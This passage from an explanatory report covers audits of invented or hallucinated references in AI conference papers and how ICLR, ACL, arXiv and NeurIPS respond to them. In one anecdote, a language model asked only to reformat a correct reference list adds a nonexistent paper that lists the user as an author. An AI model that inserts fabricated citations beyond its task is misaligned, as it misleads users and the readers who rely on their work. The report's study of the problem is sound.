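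GPTZero's program scanned most of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and flagged references it could not verify. Staff then checked these and published 100. Ansari sorted the 100 by their most obvious fault: 66 were total fabrications, 27 mixed real and invented details, 4 had an identifier belonging to another paper, 2 contained placeholder text and 1 had an invented but plausible title.

Ansari assigned each of the 100 references a second type. For 29 of them, it was a borrowed identifier, meaning a working link or preprint number that led to a different paper.

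At least one of the 100 "fabricated" references cites a real work. It cites MuSR, a paper on testing language models, but omits two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. One person classified the references, which one company's tool had flagged, so the shares of each type may not hold for other papers. Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two bad references, and one had 13.

Sakai and colleagues audited three conferences on language technology. They selected references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own venues, and flagged any whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in their databases. This flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They then checked these papers by hand, stopping at the first nonexistent or badly wrong reference in each. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and 154 of those in 2025 were at EMNLP, the last of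 the three conferences that year.

In their results, only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference had a confirmed hallucination, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all ten papers with nine or more. But papers with one or two flags were so common that they made up two-thirds of the affected papers. A rule that ignored papers with fewer than three flags would therefore save a great deal of work but miss most of the affected papers.

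Xu and colleagues, whose test of 13 chat models appears above, ran 2.2 million published references through the same title-checking program. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the 2,530 references it flagged. They found 1,301 were valid, 490 cited non-academic sources and 739 were invalid (738 in one of the paper's tables). Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 cited real works with wrong details, usually in the title.

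Sakai and colleagues report a ninefold rise in the share of affected papers from 2024 to 2025, while the share Xu and colleagues report less than doubled. Part of the difference is that Sakai and colleagues started from a very low 2024 rate, because they checked only certain references and trusted the paper in doubtful cases. In percentage points, the increases are 2.3 and 0.7, respectively. Both teams reviewed only references with unmatched titles, so neither would have found a hybrid reference with a real title.

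### References before AI

Xu and colleagues also counted invalid references from before chatbots. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one. GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS 2025 was only slightly higher, at 1.1%. The two audits used different rules, so the similar rates don't show that little had changed, but a rate of 1% cannot by itself be evidence of AI use.

In 2025, 1.61% of 14,607 papers, or about 235, had an invalid reference. Subtracting the 130 or so expected at the average rate for 2020–2024 leaves an excess of about 105. More than half of the affected papers in 2025 may therefore reflect the same problems as in earlier years. The excess could be somewhat larger, because the baseline includes two years in which authors already had ChatGPT.

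Some early cases are references to works nobody can find. A paper at USENIX Security 2022, held before ChatGPT's release, cited a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr". Xu and colleagues went through the full proceedings and found no such paper. They suggest that some untraceable references cite internal or restricted documents, so some of the untraceable works are probably real.

Other errors spread by copying. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website many AI conferences use for peer review. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they paste BibTeX records without checking them, and most relied on Google Scholar's "Cite" button to prepare references.

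These audits contain no comparable baseline for wrong years, volume numbers or pages, because they searched mainly for unmatched titles. Xu and colleagues cite older research that describes wrong names, years and page numbers as a persistent problem. The computing-education audit gives a rough baseline for errors in author lists. It found 225 references with author errors, but reviewers confirmed only 30 references as fabricated, so they found no proof of fabrication in at least 195 of the 225.

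A wrong year is very weak evidence that an author used AI, since a faulty export or a typing error could also explain it. An invented title with invented authors has far fewer other explanations, but it isn't proof. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", listed in Google Scholar. An author could have copied the reference from there without using AI.

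### Which tool produced the errors

None of these audits can determine which AI system wrote a reference, or whether that system was a deep-research agent. A published paper rarely shows how its authors compiled the reference list. Zhao and colleagues inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, but an author who polishes an abstract with a chatbot may still collect references by hand.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may be partly responsible for the steep rise in fabricated references from mid-2024. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents that can write whole sections of a paper contributed to the rise in 2025. The timing only weakly supports these explanations, because the first rise began before OpenAI launched its deep-research agent in 2025. More people asking ordinary chatbots for references could have produced the same pattern.

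The number of errors doesn't show which tool was used either. A thousand invented references could come from 2,000 suggested by a chat model that invents half of them, or from 50,000 suggested by an agent that invents 2%. Authors also remove some false references before submitting, and nobody knows how many.

The error may even have started in someone else's paper. Ansari found that one of the 100 NeurIPS references, to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", was already in the first version of another team's preprint. Ansari concludes that a language model probably learned it from its training data. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, only a year before the conference, so an author could also have copied the reference directly, or a search-enabled tool could have found it there.

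### What venues do about them

Ordinary screening misses most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also looked at 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

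Some venues now check references systematically. In November 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR announced that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics and that it would reject papers containing them. ICLR (2026) later explained that it acted on references to nonexistent documents and those with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". A program flagged suspicious references but raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

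ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without full review, a step known as desk rejection. That number covers all kinds of violations, and ICLR doesn't say how many involved references.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) acted much later in the process. During final checks for its 2026 conference, it found citations to "non-existent literature" in more than 100 accepted papers. After experts confirmed the citations a program had flagged, ACL rejected all of these papers, whether a person or a language model had written the references. Its executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

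NeurIPS was more lenient at first. In response to GPTZero's findings about its 2025 papers, its board said that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Its handbook for the following year states that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct, but that passage specifies no penalty (NeurIPS, 2026).

arXiv announced its one-year ban in May 2026. After the ban, authors must first have any new paper accepted elsewhere, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Accounts of what triggers the ban differ. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, AI-written "errors" and "incorrect references" are enough. But the original announcement, which FlowingData (2026) quotes at length, lists these only as things for which authors are responsible. The ban itself requires "incontrovertible evidence"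 that the authors did not check the AI's output. A wrong year would hardly meet that standard.

*Testing Our Foundations* reports that under ACM policy, problems caused by AI use during writing may lead to retraction, which could affect papers at ACM conferences such as the security conference CCS. It also reports that at least one computing-education journal lists fabricated references as a reason for desk rejection.

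The table compares how three of these venues would probably treat different errors, based on their published wording.

| Error | ICLR 2026 | ACL 2026 | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work does not exist | Rejection | Rejection | Ban, if it shows that authors did not check AI output |
| Real title with invented authors | Probably rejection | Unclear, since the work exists | Possibly a ban, on the same condition |
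| Real work with the year off by one | Probably no action | No action under this rule | No ban on this evidence alone |

### The dispute over penalties

Supporters of strict penalties see an invented reference as a sign that the rest of the paper may be unreliable. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, argues that if authors did not check what a language model wrote, readers can't trust anything in the paper. Fortune (2026) reports that, under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation could in principle justify rejection.

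In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) calls a reference hallucinated if an ordinary reader can't work out within a reasonable time which paper it refers to. This definition excludes small mistakes in references to papers that are easy to find. Jessica argues that references are part of a paper's evidence, so conferences should treat invented ones like invented experimental results, even when the main findings are correct. In Jessica's view, tolerating invented references would encourage authors to keep taking the risk.

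Jessica also tells of a friend who, just before a deadline, asked a language model to fix the formatting of a complete and correct reference list. The model added a nonexistent paper, with the friend listed as an author alongside famous researchers. Jessica doesn't accept this as an excuse, because the friend could have checked the result. But the case shows that an invented reference doesn't always mean the authors skipped the reading.

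Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties and against punishing authors after publication, because authors may have copied the errors from a database and reviewers accepted the affected papers for their research contributions. When a paper has only a few bad references, they would ask for a correction. Journals have editors who can correct references, while conferences leave this to the authors. They want conferences to give authors checking tools before submission.

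Authors may have copied an error from another paper's reference list, which is a good reason not to accuse them of using AI or of fraud. This is a weaker defence for citing a work that does not exist, since anyone who tried to open the work would have discovered the problem. A wrong year or a missing co-author is easy to overlook even after reading the paper, so the defence is much stronger for those errors. This supports penalising citations of nonexistent works, correcting most other errors, and judging hybrids individually.

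Whether a penalty is fair also depends on how a conference confirms an error and when it acts. ICLR's program raised false alarms, and its human checks and appeals protect authors against them. ACL also had people confirm each case, but it rejected papers after authors had prepared their final versions and some may already have booked travel. A check at submission could have found many of these references while authors still had time to correct them. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70% strongly supported automatic reference checks in submission systems, and only 3% opposed them.
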